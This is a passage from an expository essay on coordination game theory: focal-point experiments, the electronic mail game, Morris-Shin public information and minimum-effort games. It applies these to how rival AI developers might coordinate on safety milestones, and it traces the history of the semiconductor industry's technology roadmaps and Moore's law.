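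Bardsley and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts by giving the same people three tasks: picking a label freely, guessing what a picker had chosen, and matching a partner. If free picks show how a level-0 player behaves and guesses show how a level-1 player does, the matching task should show whether people are doing something else. The results gave some support to both accounts. In their survey, Crawford and colleagues doubt that the tasks can be compared so easily, since people know whether they are picking or playing a game. They also point out that team reasoning is hard to apply when players' payoffs differ a lot, because no single rule is then best for everybody. For example, Player 1 would prefer that both players choose the letter that comes last.

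Depending on the game, people may choose their best response to what they expect the other player to do, or they may reason collectively about what is best for the pair. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, gave players three possible matches, one of which was always best for the pair. Players were more likely to reason collectively when that match also gave more equal payoffs than the others. This suggests that rival developers are more likely to coordinate on a safety line if it burdens them about equally.

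### Raising the stakes

One objection to these results is that people may not think hard when only five dollars is at stake. Parravano and Poulsen tested this with 288 students, who each chose once between A and B. They set the basic payoff at £0.50, £5 or £15, and in the unequal games a player's preferred match paid 20% more.

| Basic payoff | Match rate, equal payoffs | Match rate, unequal payoffs |
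|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 74.6% | 49.7% |
| £5 | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| £15 | 95.8% | 49.7% |

With equal payoffs and £15 at stake, 47 of the 48 players chose A. Higher stakes did nothing for the players whose interests differed.

The results in the table may not apply to AI developers, because the experiment raised the stakes and the disagreement together. Each player earned £1 more from their preferred match when the basic payoff was £5, and £3 more when it was £15. The threat of an AI disaster could make agreement far more important to developers without increasing their disagreement about where to draw the line. A game with payoffs of £15 and £16 would be closer to that situation, but Parravano and Poulsen left it for future work.

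### Bargaining, hidden payoffs and talk

Labels help people coordinate more when the problem looks like bargaining. In one series of experiments that Isoni and colleagues review, two players saw a grid with a base for each player and some discs worth money. Each player privately claimed discs. If both claimed the same disc, they both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. Distance served as the label, because a player could claim the discs nearer to their own base and leave the others.

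When the two discs had equal value, players earned 84% of the available money if each disc was near a different base, and 47% if distance gave no clue. With discs worth 6 and 5, the clue raised earnings from 49% to 65%. With 8 and 3, it raised them only from 46% to 51%, and with 10 and 1 it made no significant difference. So in this setting, a clue like distance can help players coordinate when their interests conflict slightly, but it helps little or not at all when the conflict is large.

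Real rivals often don't know exactly what an agreement is worth to each other, and this ignorance can make coordination harder. Isoni and others tested its effect by hiding the disc values. Some players knew only what the discs were worth to themselves, and others didn't even know which disc was worth more to them. Both groups chose the nearby disc less often than players in comparable games with full information, although being unable to see the conflict might have given them less reason to dwell on it. Keeping secret what each developer would lose from a pause would therefore be a poor way to make developers agree on one.

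Another experiment separated the effect of disagreeing over which option to choose from the effect of unequal payoffs. In the "pizza night" game, a couple can meet at either of two pizza restaurants. The wife likes pizza more than her husband does, so she gains more wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Pairs in this game coordinated more often than pairs whose members preferred different options, even when the pizza night payoffs were 17 for one player and 4 for the other. They still did somewhat worse than pairs with equal payoffs.

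Schelling thought that labels would matter in open negotiation too. To test this, Isoni and other researchers gave players 90 seconds to make and revise claims on a shared screen. The players tried first to leave no money unclaimed, and then to divide it as equally as they could. The label mattered mainly when several divisions were equally good on both counts, and then it influenced who got the larger share. A focal point therefore seems to serve mainly as a tie-breaker in open bargaining. Developers who could negotiate might pay more attention to what each of them would give up under a safety line than to how famous the line was.

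### Making the label harder to miss

If conflict draws attention away from the label, a more conspicuous label might draw it back. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested this with pictures of pies. Each pie had one red slice and between one and ten white slices, and the red slice stood out more when there were more white ones. Two players got paid only if they chose the same slice. One white slice had its own payoffs, and any other white slices paid the same as the red one.

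The table gives match rates for pies with two slices and pies with eleven. Each of the 210 participants in the experiment saw only one kind of pie.

| Red slice pays | Special white slice pays | Match rate, 2 slices | Match rate, 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 58% | 85% |
| 10.1, 10 | 10, 10.1 | 50% | 61% |
| 11, 10 | 10, 11 | 50% | 58% |
| 13, 8 | 8, 13 | 49% | 57% |
| 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 49% | 57% |
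| 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 93% | 59% |

In the four games with a conflict, the more salient label raised the match rate by 8 to 11 percentage points. The match rate improved even when the conflict was severe, which the earlier experiments gave little reason to expect. But players with a conflict and a very salient label matched only about as often as players with no conflict and a weakly salient one. A moderate increase in salience was not reliable either, since the match rates for these four games with three slices ranged from 42% to 57%.

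In the last row of the table, both players would have been better off with the white slice. Nearly all players chose it when there were only two slices, but once the red slice became more conspicuous, about a quarter chose red instead and matches became much less common. By analogy, a milestone from a famous scenario could draw some developers away from a less famous milestone that would be better for all of them.

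Rojo Arjona and colleagues also showed all four kinds of pie to 98 other people. These players chose the red slice more often, by about 11 percentage points overall, and the number of slices no longer made a significant difference. With eleven slices, the match rate in the games with a conflict was between 66% and 71%. The researchers suggest that people who notice how useful the red slice is in a large pie keep using it in a small one. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first round, which fits that explanation. If the same holds for companies, developers that had already coordinated on something easy, such as a common test, might find it easier to coordinate on something that requires sacrifices.

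### A leader and a laggard

Suppose two developers could begin stricter safeguards at either an early or a late milestone. The early one is worth 5 to the leader and 6 to the laggard, because it stops the leader from getting further ahead. The late one is worth 6 to the leader and 5 to the laggard. If they pick different milestones, their precautions don't fit together and are worth nothing to either. A well-known scenario points to the early one.

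The leader should choose the early milestone if it is more than 6/11, or about 55%, sure that the laggard will do so. If both milestones were worth the same to it, the threshold would be 50%, so the disagreement raises it only slightly. Even if the late milestone were worth 10 to the leader instead of 6, the threshold would be only 67%. The scenario fails because the disagreement makes it hard for the leader to be that confident. In Parravano and Poulsen's version of this game, fewer than half of the players in the laggard's position chose the label. A leader that expected the same of its rival would choose the late milestone.

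One remedy is a line that burdens both companies equally, but they may disagree about what counts as equal. A six-month pause is the same length for everyone, yet the leader could lose its lead while the laggard loses very little. Isoni and colleagues describe lottery experiments in which two players with different prizes divided 100 points, with each point giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. When the players knew only their own prize, they often split the points equally. When both knew both prizes, they often divided the points so that their expected winnings were equal. Developers that know more about each other's finances could face the same choice between two kinds of equality.

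Rivals might treat the leader's position as a cue and coordinate on the milestone the leader prefers, though this would favor a late one. In another experiment in the review, player A preferred a match worth 600 points to A and 200 to B, while player B preferred one with the payoffs reversed. They reached A's favorite only 19% of the time. When both knew that A had chosen first, they reached it 62% of the time, even though B couldn't see A's choice.

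Each company also has a reason to promote whichever scenario draws the line where the company wants it. Isoni and colleagues leave open whether sophisticated players can steer a negotiation towards cues that favor them. If developers suspected one another of trying this, they might stop treating any scenario as a neutral guide to what the others would do.

### How far the laboratory results carry

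Most players in these experiments were students, and most games had two players, a few options and payoffs of less than £20. AI companies have advisers and months to think, which might help them coordinate. In an experiment by Sitzia and Zheng, described by Isoni and colleagues, pairs who decided together chose the salient option more often than individuals did, especially when the conflict of interest was small. But having more companies makes coordination harder. In the eleven-slice pie game, about 72% of players chose the red slice when their interests clearly differed. If five developers each independently followed a label with that probability, all five would do so only about 19% of the time.

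The players usually chose without talking to each other or learning how earlier rounds had turned out. Developers can make public statements and watch their rivals, so they could build up conventions that the players couldn't. This advantage is smaller for an event that happens only once. Companies may get many chances to agree on how to test a model, but the first automation of AI research will have no exact precedent. Crawford and colleagues think level-k models are particularly useful in games without clear precedents, because players can't have learned what to expect.

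Perhaps the most important difference between these games and AI development is in the payoffs. In nearly all of the games, players who fail to match get nothing, so neither can gain by choosing differently from the other. A developer, however, may do very well by going fast while its rival is careful. The experiments therefore test whether rivals can agree on where to be careful, but not whether they would resist the temptation to skip being careful altogether.

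## How a public scenario changes what rivals expect of each other

In most of those experiments, players had to guess what a partner might do from the game alone. Developers can also read what the rest of the industry reads. A published scenario can therefore change their behavior even if it contains no new information about AI, because each developer learns that the others have read it too.

### Knowing what a rival knows

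In the assurance game, each of the two developers does better by being careful only if its rival is at least 2/3 likely to be careful. Suppose both have privately concluded that automating AI research will be dangerous. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other has reached the same conclusion, and that a rival that hasn't will go fast. Both therefore go fast, although they agree about the danger.

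If a consultant tells Developer 1 in confidence that Developer 2 shares its view, Developer 2 is still only 60% sure that Developer 1 sees the danger, so it goes fast. Developer 1 expects this and goes fast too. Telling each developer separately may not help either. Each then knows that the other sees the danger, but Developer 1 doesn't know that Developer 2 has been told, so it may still expect Developer 2 to race. If both developers publicly endorse the same report, all these doubts are removed. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium, though mutual speed is one too.

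Advertisers pay for this effect. Michael Chwe found that they pay more per viewer when the audience is large (cited in Morris and Shin, *Social Value of Public Information*, 2002). Companies are more likely to buy this expensive advertising for products with a prominent social side, because the buyers care who else has seen the ad.

A public event that has no direct bearing on the economy can still change it, because people expect one another to react. Economists call such an event a sunspot. (William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the 19th century, thought that real ones affected harvests.) A scenario about AI usually contains some information about what is coming and also shapes what companies expect of each other.

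### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* how badly coordination can fail when players know a great deal about each other's knowledge but lack common knowledge. Two players have to coordinate, but only one learns which of two games they are playing. Their computers then exchange automatic messages, any of which may fail to arrive.

Suppose a new kind of model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and only Developer 1 finds out which. If it is harmless, each developer does better by going fast whatever the other does. If it is dangerous, they are in the assurance game, and Developer 1's computer sends a warning to Developer 2's computer. Developer 2's computer sends back a confirmation, Developer 1's computer confirms that, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when a message is lost. Each developer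 sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

1. If the model is harmless, Developer 1 goes fast.
2. If Developer 2 receives no warning, the model is almost certainly harmless. There is only about a 1% chance that it is dangerous and the warning got lost. Developer 2 goes fast.
3. Suppose Developer 1 has sent a warning and received no confirmation. Either the warning got lost, which had a 1% chance of happening, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. Developer 2 is therefore slightly more likely than not to have heard nothing, and to be going fast. Developer 1 can be at most 49.7% sure that its rival will be careful. It needs to be 66.7% sure, so it goes fast.
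4. Suppose Developer 2 has received the warning, confirmed it and heard nothing more. It knows that the model is dangerous. But its confirmation is slightly more likely to have got lost than the reply to it, and in that case Developer 1 is going fast for the reason in step 3. Developer 2 goes fast too.
5. The same reasoning applies after every later message.

A dangerous model triggers an average of a hundred messages between the developers, but they still never become careful. If they had heard the warning together in one room, there could have been an equilibrium in which they were careful.

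This argument depends on the payoffs. At each step from the third on, a developer is just under 50% sure that its rival will be careful, which is too little if it needs to be 2/3 sure before being careful itself. If it needed only 1/3, the argument would fail at step 3, and the developers could coordinate on being careful after a few messages. So unreliable communication prevents coordination when caution is the riskier choice, as in the assurance game used here.

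Real people would probably not follow the chain very far, since most players in the level-k experiments seemed to stop after one to three steps. Two people who reason like that would treat twenty confirmations as certainty and could coordinate perfectly well. The game is a poor forecast of what well-informed executives will do, but it does show a weakness in private assurances, because the last one is always unconfirmed no matter how many the executives exchange.

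Adding more players doesn't necessarily remove the weakness. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of three or more whose members meet publicly but never all at once. If one set of developers meets in London and an overlapping set meets in Singapore, every developer could discuss the same scenario without the whole group having common knowledge of it.

### When everyone leans on the same scenario

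A public account that helps companies coordinate can also lead them to coordinate on a mistake. In Morris and Shin's model, many players each choose a number, and each wants its number to be close to both an unknown true value, θ, and the numbers the others choose. For example, θ could be the date when AI companies will automate AI research, and each company's choice, a, could be the date by which it will have stricter safeguards ready. A company wants to avoid the danger of preparing too late and the expense of preparing too early, but it also wants to prepare when its rivals do.

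The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much a company cares about matching the others. Its best choice is

a = (1 − r) × (its estimate of θ) + r × (its estimate of the average choice).

Every company sees the same public signal, y, such as a shared scenario. Each also has a private signal, x, such as results from its own unreleased models. Both signals equal θ plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision. The public signal has precision α, and the private signal has precision β.

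A company that cared only about the truth would weight the two by their precision and choose (αy + βx)/(α + β). A company that also wants to match its rivals chooses

a = [αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)].

Suppose the signals are equally precise, with α = β = 1, and that r is 0.8. The scenario then gets a weight of 1/1.2, or 0.83, instead of 0.50, and the company's own evidence gets 0.17.

The scenario gets extra weight because each company has to guess what the others think. A company gives its private signal a weight of 1/2 when it estimates θ, but only 1/4 when it estimates its rivals' average estimate, because half of that average comes from the scenario, which it has read, and it has to guess the other half. The weight falls to 1/8 when it estimates what its rivals think the average estimate is. With each further layer of guessing, the company's answer moves closer to the scenario's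 estimate.

Now suppose that companies will automate AI research in January 2029, but the scenario puts it in January 2032. The companies' private signals are right on average, and together they are excellent evidence that the scenario is wrong. If each company cared only about the truth, they would plan on average for the middle of 2030, a year and a half late. With r at 0.8, each gives its own signal little weight, and they plan on average for the middle of 2031, two and a half years late.

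Morris and Shin emphasize that this overreaction requires no wishful thinking or irrationality, and they call public information a "double-edged instrument" because of it. They add that if gathering private evidence takes money or effort, players have less reason to do it when the evidence has so little effect on their actions. A dominant scenario could therefore discourage the research that might have corrected it.

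### How bad a scenario has to be to do harm

Morris and Shin measure social welfare by how close the players' choices are to the truth. The average squared error is

[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]².

The table shows this for β = 1 and r = 0.8, and its last column covers companies that ignore each other (r = 0).

| Precision of the scenario (α) | Weight on the scenario | Average squared error | Error if companies ignored each other |
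|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no scenario) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 38% | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Improving a very imprecise scenario increases the error at first, because companies start to rely on it faster than it becomes reliable. In this example, the error peaks when the scenario is 12% as precise as a company's own information. In general, a small improvement in public information is harmful if this precision ratio, α/β, is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). This is possible only if r is above 1/2, meaning that players care more about matching each other than about being right.

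In *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, Svensson (2006) argued that the result is closer to a case for central banks to say more, though many readers had taken it as a case for saying less. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 3/4. Better public information therefore does harm only if its error variance is more than eight times a private forecaster's. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on economic data than any private forecaster. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

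Morris and Shin, joined by Hui Tong, accepted these conclusions in their reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. But they pointed out that the second comparison requires a more precise public signal than the first. A public signal is better than none only if its precision is at least 2r − 1 times that of the private signal, and this fraction approaches 1 as r does.

Svensson's reason for optimism applies poorly to AI. A central bank usually knows more about the economy than a private forecaster does, but people outside the frontier developers can't see the newest models. Still, by his arithmetic, small improvements in a scenario's accuracy can do harm only if its typical error is more than about 2.8 times a company's own. But with r at 0.8, a scenario whose typical error is only 30% larger than a company's own is worse than no scenario. That comparison is somewhat artificial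 because, as Svensson notes, there is always some public information. Nobody has measured r for AI developers, either.

The assumption that errors are independent may also fail. A flawed conventional wisdom can bias both the public account and everyone's private judgment. In an example by Morris and colleagues, two players share an error, and a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which draws on a source containing the same error, or a less precise estimate free of it. If the shared error affects the bank's source twice as strongly as the players, publishing the best estimate gives an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for the less precise one. Svensson considered it more sensible to assume that the error affects both equally, which lowers the figure for the best estimate to 0.20, well below 0.35. So independence matters most when a scenario's writers are more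 exposed to the field's assumptions than its readers are.

An influential scenario can also distort the evidence available to later scenario writers. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank that is very good at shaping the market's beliefs will find its own views reflected back when it looks to the market for information. Scenario writers could have the same problem. If a famous scenario uses the date 2029 and companies begin to plan around it, a later writer who surveys their plans will find what looks like independent support for that date.

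The model may exaggerate the harm. In it, matching is a contest in which one player's gain is another's loss, so society gets nothing from it. Safety coordination is different if common safeguards protect everyone. If society valued having companies act together as much as the companies do, the weight of 0.83 on the scenario would be right. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a wider class of such models. They find that people respond more strongly to public information when each wants to do what others do, and that this makes total activity more volatile. Whether the response is excessive depends on how much society gains from coordination. That gain may justify following an imperfect scenario when companies are choosing a common test, but if they all rely on the same wrong date for a dangerous capability, the result could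 be much worse than if they had planned for different dates.

### How effort collapses in large groups

The Morris and Shin model has only one equilibrium for any given signals, so it can't show whether people will escape a bad equilibrium for a better one. Minimum-effort experiments test this directly. In the best known, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. In each round, a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort.

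| | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest effort in the group is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses 7 | $1.30 | $0.10 |
| Player chooses 1 | not possible | $0.70 |

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number is. All the players prefer the equilibrium at 7, and nobody can gain by choosing a lower number than the others. But effort above the lowest number anyone chooses is wasted, much like strict security at only one company.

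The researchers ran the game for ten rounds with seven groups of 14 to 16 students, who learned only the group's minimum after each round. In the first round, 31% of the 107 students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1, and the minimum had fallen to 1 in every group. When the same two people played together every round, 12 of the 14 pairs ended with both choosing 7.

Players need more confidence in each partner when they have more partners, which helps to explain the difference. If the only options were 7 and 1, choosing 7 would be worthwhile for a player at least 50% sure that nobody else would choose 1. That means being 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of 15 partners who choose independently. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty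 about each other and to the way they adapt over time. Standard refinements of equilibrium, which are meant to rule out the less plausible equilibria by logic alone, don't explain it.

The same students also played a version in which higher effort cost nothing. Most moved up to 7, but when the researchers brought the cost back, effort collapsed again. This weakens the hope, raised by the pie experiment, that coordinating on something easy will prepare companies to coordinate on something costly. There are fewer frontier developers than students in these groups, which should help them coordinate. But there are more than two, and one newcomer or doubtful rival could be enough to lower everyone's effort.

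### Recommendations and advice read aloud

The students in those large groups had no one to suggest an effort level. Later experiments added a recommendation that nobody had to follow. Experimenters call this an assignment, and call it credible if players follow it. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, tested recommendations from an outside party in games with several equilibria. In this experiment and a similar later one, up to half of the players followed a recommendation that led away from the equilibrium that was best for everyone. So an outsider with no power over the payoffs could change many people's choices, including for the worse, but could not count on everyone to follow.

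Recommending the best equilibrium is easier. *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* reports an experiment with a stag hunt, or assurance game. Most players failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium without a recommendation, but most always coordinated on it when it was recommended. The recommendation worked equally well whether it was common knowledge or only "almost common knowledge".

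Publicity mattered more in the minimum-effort game. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, had groups of eight play for ten rounds and then leave written advice for the people who would take their places. The researchers compared three ways of passing the advice on:

- Private: each new player saw only the advice from their own predecessor.
- Almost common knowledge: each new player received a sheet with the advice from all the predecessors.
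- Common knowledge: each new player received the sheet, and the experimenter also read the advice aloud.

Players coordinated on high effort when the advice was common knowledge, but giving everyone the same sheet was not enough to achieve this. Reading the sheet aloud added nothing to the advice, but it let each player know that the others had heard it.

The two experiments gave different results on how much publicity a recommendation needs, perhaps because the games had different numbers of options and players. In a stag hunt with two equilibria, players have to trust one clear suggestion. The minimum-effort game has seven equilibria, and one skeptic can spoil the result for the other seven players. Frontier safety is more like the minimum-effort game if a single careless company can cause a disaster.

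It also matters whether the same people keep meeting. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (2011) found that a recommendation to choose the best outcome overcame coordination failure in groups whose members stayed together, while randomly reshuffled groups had more difficulty. This is encouraging for AI developers, since the leading companies face mostly the same rivals from year to year.

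Players are less likely to follow a recommendation when they can gain by ignoring it. Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005), in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, gave players recommendations in a repeated game about contributing to a common fund. In the standard version of this game, a player who keeps their money gains at the others' expense, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers found that recommendations could raise the group's earnings, but that it was hard to find ones players would follow.

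### Who should publish a scenario, and how

A scenario meant to coordinate developers should reach all of them at the same time, and each should see the others receive it. Confidential briefings may be better for discussing sensitive evidence, but they leave each company guessing what its rivals heard. The closest equivalent to reading advice aloud would be a meeting where every frontier developer publicly acknowledges the same document. A joint statement can partly serve the same purpose, though employees who sign one, as many did in 2026, can't speak for what their companies will do.

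A public scenario should also recommend an action. Players in the successful experiments received a recommended choice, which a forecast alone doesn't provide. If two developers both expect automated AI research in 2029, one might prepare to pause while the other hurries to get there first. A scenario that presents a race as inevitable could even make racing the focal point.

The publisher needs good information and no stake in which company wins. A frontier developer has the best view of its own models, but its rivals may suspect it of choosing a milestone that suits it. An outside group is more neutral but has less access. An independent body could address both problems by collecting private evidence from all the developers and publishing a combined assessment. In the Morris and Shin model, this would make the public signal more precise and use the private evidence that the companies neglect.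 The body would have to ask for evidence about capabilities, such as test results, and not just for the companies' timelines, which may repeat those in the last famous scenario.

Frequent updates also have a drawback. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade reports because officials thought errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile. For the same reason, a scenario's publisher could follow a fixed schedule and issue an unscheduled revision only for a major change. Developers would then know which version their rivals were using.

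Wide publicity helps companies coordinate, but it also magnifies a scenario's errors. Svensson cites work by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann showing that it is sometimes better to give public information to only some of the players. That would limit overreaction, but it would also destroy the common knowledge that careful developers need. It might be better to publicize the trigger and the response widely while openly stating that the date is uncertain. If a scenario recommends stricter safeguards when AI systems can do most AI research, a company that follows it can still act on time even if the forecast date is wrong by three years. The company would need to have the safeguards ready early, and all the developers would need to be able to tell when the trigger had occurred.

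## What the semiconductor roadmaps coordinated

The chip industry worked in much this way for over twenty years. Starting in 1992, competing chip makers and their suppliers met regularly to write a roadmap, a published timetable of technical targets that firms could plan by. This shows that fierce rivals can organize their work around one account of a technology's future. But the chip makers wanted to keep up a fast pace, whereas AI developers would need a roadmap to help them be careful.

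### Technologies that have to arrive together

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of electronic switches called transistors. Manufacturers build the transistors and wires in layers, using light to print the pattern for each layer in a step called lithography. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), each new generation of lithography equipment has typically made the features on a chip about 30% smaller. This shrinks both the length and width of a transistor, so it takes up about half as much area on the silicon (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

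A chip maker can't use a new lithography machine without masks that hold the patterns, a light-sensitive coating called a resist, instruments that can measure smaller features, equipment for testing the finished chips, and software for designing them. Many of these come from separate firms and take years to develop. If one supplier finishes late, it holds up everyone else, and the suppliers that finished earlier have spent money on products nobody can use yet.

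Suppose a lithography company and a resist company can each be ready in two years or in three, and chip makers can start the new generation only when they have both products. If both companies hurry, each gets 5. If neither does, each gets 4. If only one hurries, it bears the extra cost without any benefit and gets 2, while the other still gets 4.

| | Resist ready in 2 years | Resist ready in 3 years |
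|---|---|---|
| Lithography ready in 2 years | 5, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Lithography ready in 3 years | 4, 2 | 4, 4 |

This is another assurance game, and a company should hurry only if it is at least 2/3 sure that the other will, which is the same threshold as for the two AI developers. Here, though, hurrying is the choice that benefits a company only if all the others make it too. A public timetable can help because it gives every supplier the same reason to expect the others to be ready in a particular year.

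### From a national plan to an international one

The American roadmaps grew out of a fear of Japan, whose chip makers overtook their American rivals in the mid-1980s. In 1987 American companies formed SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the US Defense Department. Spencer and Seidel (2004), both of SEMATECH, recount in *International Technology Roadmaps* that about 20 planners from its future members led workshops in 1987 and 1988 to work out what technologies they would need. In 1991 a government advisory committee backed a bolder plan to put the industry about one generation ahead of schedule by 2000. Companies generally thought they could speed up, but wondered whether it would be worth the money.

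The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over the work. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, led its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups had prepared drafts beforehand and picked out the main issues. They alternated between separate and joint sessions to reach agreement, and took the remaining issues to an open debate at the end. They also divided up the target cost of processing silicon, $4 per square centimeter, allowing 35% ($1.40) for lithography, 20% for cleaning, and so on. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments later called this edition of the roadmap a "pretty rushed job" compared with its successors (quoted in the National Research Council's *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2004)).

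Almost 300 people met to update the roadmap in 1994, and they assumed that the number of components on a chip would keep quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the roadmap kept the historical rate. Schelling had given a similar explanation for why negotiators tend to settle on existing borders. Someone who wanted a slower rate could have proposed four years, or five, or a gradual decline, but the old rate was the only one that everyone already had in mind.

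The third and last national edition came out in 1997. In April 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part, ten years after SEMATECH had turned away the Japanese company NEC. Flamm explains that the association invited them partly because American companies did not lead in all the technologies that a new generation required. The first full international edition followed in 1999.

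The international roadmap ended with its 2015 edition, published in 2016. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, produced its first report in 2017, according to Irei Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. By then, making transistors smaller was no longer the industry's only clear direction. Companies were also adding functions such as sensing and wireless communication, which don't necessarily improve as transistors shrink. The cost of a leading factory had been doubling about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, so only the largest companies could keep up.

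### How the working groups set a date

By 2001 the process had settled into a routine. That year 839 experts from five regions volunteered, as the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) records. Just over half worked for chip makers. Most of the rest came in similar numbers from the suppliers of equipment and materials and from research bodies such as universities. They worked in steps:

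1. A committee with two to four members from each region drew up a table of the main targets for the next 15 years, such as the size of the smallest features.
2. Twelve working groups, on subjects such as lithography, testing and chip design, worked out what those targets would demand of their own fields.
3. Each group could link its requirements to a "driver" in the main table. If the committee moved the driver forward by a year, the linked requirements moved with it by default.
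4. The groups colored each requirement white if manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew how to meet it in production.
5. The groups compared their work at three international meetings and collected comments from a wider circle at public workshops.
6. They rewrote the whole roadmap every two years and updated its tables in the years between.

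The committee based its targets partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical pace. It saw this as a counterweight to the working groups, which tended to be conservative about their own fields. The roadmap was therefore partly a forecast and partly a challenge.

The roadmap's dates marked when a technology would reach production, defined as any two companies making 10,000 parts a month with it. The roadmap left companies free to choose how to meet a target. Its writers gave examples of possible solutions but endorsed none of them, because they didn't want to discourage new ideas.

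Red requirements were the most useful warnings. Engineers called a column of them a "red brick wall", because progress would stop there without a breakthrough. The 1999 edition showed a wall that the industry could hit by 2005. The 2001 edition said it could come as early as 2003, because the industry was moving faster than expected. Its writers also complained that some readers treated every number as certain, whatever its color.

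Kyu explains that the 15-year horizon helped divide up the research. Companies would pay for most of the work on the next two generations themselves. All parts of the industry would share the research for the two after that, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the research on later generations. But nobody was assigned to meet the targets, and the roadmap included no budget for it. The whole exercise cost only about $1 million a year in the mid-1990s.

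The roadmap changed at least some decisions. The 1992 groups concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH's board responded in 1993 by ordering new programs in those areas. Spencer and Seidel had an interest in presenting their consortium's work as a success, but this example links a specific decision to one of the groups' findings. They also report that the US government used the roadmap to help set its research priorities.

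### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy

The historical rate behind the roadmaps was Moore's law. In 1965 Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. The press and the industry later settled on 18 months, which Flamm points out is halfway between Moore's two figures.

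People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but showing that it came true because the industry believed it would take a definite forecast and evidence that firms acted on it. The forecast was less definite than its fame suggests. In 1965 Moore was writing about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. By 1975 he had switched to the most complex chips on the market, and his chart had no points for 1965 to 1968 because no product from those years came close to the limit. Later versions of the law covered memory chips, then microprocessors, and sometimes computing speed. The density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, but people attached Moore's name to that pace afterward. Part of the law's apparent accuracy therefore comes from repeated changes to its content. Moore later said he didn't think anybody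 had planned their business around his 1975 forecast.

Competition can also explain much of the steady pace. In the late 1970s, most American memory makers tried ambitious new techniques for their next chip and were delayed. Earlier, a delay like that could have pushed back the whole generation of chips, but this time Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years sooner, and took the lead. After that, no group of companies could fall behind without losing customers to another.

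Flamm suggests that companies in the 1980s kept to the timetable because they expected all their competitors to keep to it. They might have earned more on a different schedule if the others had been slower too. On this view, Moore's law was a focal point. Competition made each firm want to match its rivals, and firms used the law to judge what pace that required. Flamm offers this as an interpretation and doesn't test it against companies' plans.

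*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to drive innovation, sell his companies' chips and beat other manufacturers. Intel could keep pace with the law only if other firms developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They then set up the national and international roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation. Lécuyer credits their management of the roadmaps with helping Intel to dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

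This is hard to reconcile with Moore's modesty about his 1975 forecast, unless he saw its uses only later. It also complicates the roadmap's claim to neutrality. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* (2013) carries a notice that it was written without regard to commercial considerations about individual products. The engineers in the working groups may have ignored such considerations, but Intel still benefited from a pace it could afford.

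Belief in the roadmaps had limits. The table, based on figures that Kyu collected, shows how the target area for a single memory cell changed from edition to edition. A smaller area is harder to achieve.

| Edition | Target for 2013 (square micrometers) | Target for 2017 (square micrometers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.0041 | none |
| 2003 | 0.0061 | 0.0025 |
| 2007 | 0.0061 | 0.0024 |
| 2009 | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
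| 2011 | 0.0031 | 0.0013 |
| 2013 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |
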